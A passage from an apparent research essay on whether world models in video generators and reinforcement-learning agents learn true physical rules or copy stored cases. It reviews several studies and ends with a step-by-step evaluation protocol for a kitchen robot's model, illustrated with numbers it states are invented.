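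*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) accepts that video models imitate the nearest example, but finds that the models contain physical information their videos don't reflect. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models handle motion under a single physical law better than events that involve several, such as a fall followed by a collision. The models have difficulty carrying an object's position and speed from one stage to the next.

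Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested whether three publicly available video generators copy the nearest familiar case or fall back on one typical value. They requested videos with a particular gravity, bounciness or other property, then tracked the object to calculate the value it actually showed. Neither explanation fitted the results. In two of the generators, the random seed that starts the process largely determined the value, whatever the request, so the same seed kept producing the same wrong gravity. Averaging over seeds would make this look like ordinary noise around a typical value.

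This doesn't refute the earlier evidence of copying. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't control the generators' training data, and their simple scenes look unlike most real video. They could also measure only clips with trackable motion, and for one generator these made up a quarter of the clips within the ordinary range.

A reinforcement-learning agent suits the controlled version of this test because its replay buffer records everything the model has trained on. Researchers can remove a band of speeds or positions, retrain the model, and compare each prediction with the true outcome and the nearest stored one. To do this, they need either the simulator's true states or a reliable tracker. The method already works for continuous quantities. If the environment is random, they should repeat each test with several seeds and report each seed's results separately.

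### Does a model need the true rules?

An agent needs good predictions where it acts, and it may get them without learning the true rules. Liu and colleagues' model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the model that encoded forces. Vafa and colleagues found Othello models that got the board wrong but still recovered enough of it to determine the legal moves. A model that does not represent a distinction may also save capacity for something more useful.

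Nixon's theorem makes part of this argument precise. If no controller in the chosen family can distinguish two histories, treating them as one state does not reduce those controllers' performance, provided the objective depends only on the controllers' observations and actions. If merged histories differ by at most ε, the error in a policy's value is at most L·T·ε, where T is the horizon and L measures how strongly the reward depends on the observations. The bound may be useless when the reward depends on something the agent can't observe.

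Vafa and colleagues reply that incorrect models are fragile. The shortest-route model was almost perfect until one turn in a hundred was changed. A driver can't know in advance which streets will be closed, and an agent that keeps learning will reach new situations. Nixon's guarantee also covers only the chosen controllers. A new controller with more memory or a longer horizon may depend on a distinction that the model has lost.

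But a model can fail a test of the rules and still be robust. The random-walk model treated equal states differently about half the time, yet 97% of its routes stayed valid when every turn had a 50% chance of a detour. These compression errors can matter little if the agent never needs the continuations on which the model is inconsistent.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well researchers can specify a model's future use. For a robot that will repeat one trip in a closed room, a table of stored cases may be enough. If other people will give the robot new tasks, researchers need evidence from policies and disturbances that the training data didn't include.

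### A worked protocol for the kitchen robot

Suppose researchers want to know what the kitchen model has learned from its thousand trips. They freeze the model, keep its complete training log, and use a simulator that can save and restore any state. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

1. **Remove easy matches.** The researchers hold out whole trips and measure how far each test transition is from the nearest one in training. They report errors separately for near and distant transitions.

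2. **Run the baselines.** After ten steps, the model misplaces the mug by an average of 0.02 tiles. The error is 0.30 for repeating the last state and 0.03 for copying the nearest stored trajectory. The model removes 93% of the first baseline's error but only 33% of the second's. A copy trained without actions also scores 0.02, because the robot always does the same thing. So far, the model might have learned neither the rules nor the effects of actions.

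3. **Break one regularity at a time.** A different policy carries the mug to the fridge. The model's error is 0.05 tiles, while the nearest stored trajectory is off by four, so the model isn't just copying cases. Then the robot leaves the sink with an empty gripper, and in 85% of attempts the model predicts that the mug moves too. It has apparently learned the shortcut. The training data do include walks with an empty gripper elsewhere in the kitchen, so they offered some evidence against it.

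4. **Compare histories.** The researchers choose two routes to the sink that end in the same state and reveal the same facts about the cook. They sample 200 rollouts after each, with the same planned actions. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 0.4, compared with 0.1 between two sets sampled after the same route. The model's predictions depend on the route when they shouldn't. For the distinction test, the researchers change only whether the gripper holds the mug, and check that the predictions differ in the same way as the simulator's results.

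5. **Train copies on small datasets.** Each copy learns a new label that depends only on the true state, such as whether the gripper is holding something, from 50 examples near the shelf and the table. If the copies give the wrong label at the sink, the shortcut probably affects the model's representation as well as its predictions.

6. **Search for errors.** A program looks for ten-step action sequences that produce the largest errors, and the researchers compare these with the errors for random sequences. Because the cook moves unpredictably, they count a predicted outcome as impossible only if it never occurs in 1,000 simulator runs from the same state with the same actions.

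7. **Add detours to a real task.** The robot plans with the model while the researchers replace 1%, 10% and then 50% of its actions with random ones. A second robot uses the same planner with the simulator in place of the model. If only the first robot fails, the model is to blame. If both fail, the planner or the task may be the problem.

After this, the researchers add 50 examples of the robot leaving the sink with an empty gripper to the training data and retrain the model. A correct prediction at the sink would no longer prove much, since the model could have memorised the new examples. So they test a situation missing from the training data, such as the robot setting the mug down halfway along the north wall and moving on without it. If the model still predicts that the mug moves with the robot, the extra data corrected its predictions at the sink but left the shortcut in place elsewhere.
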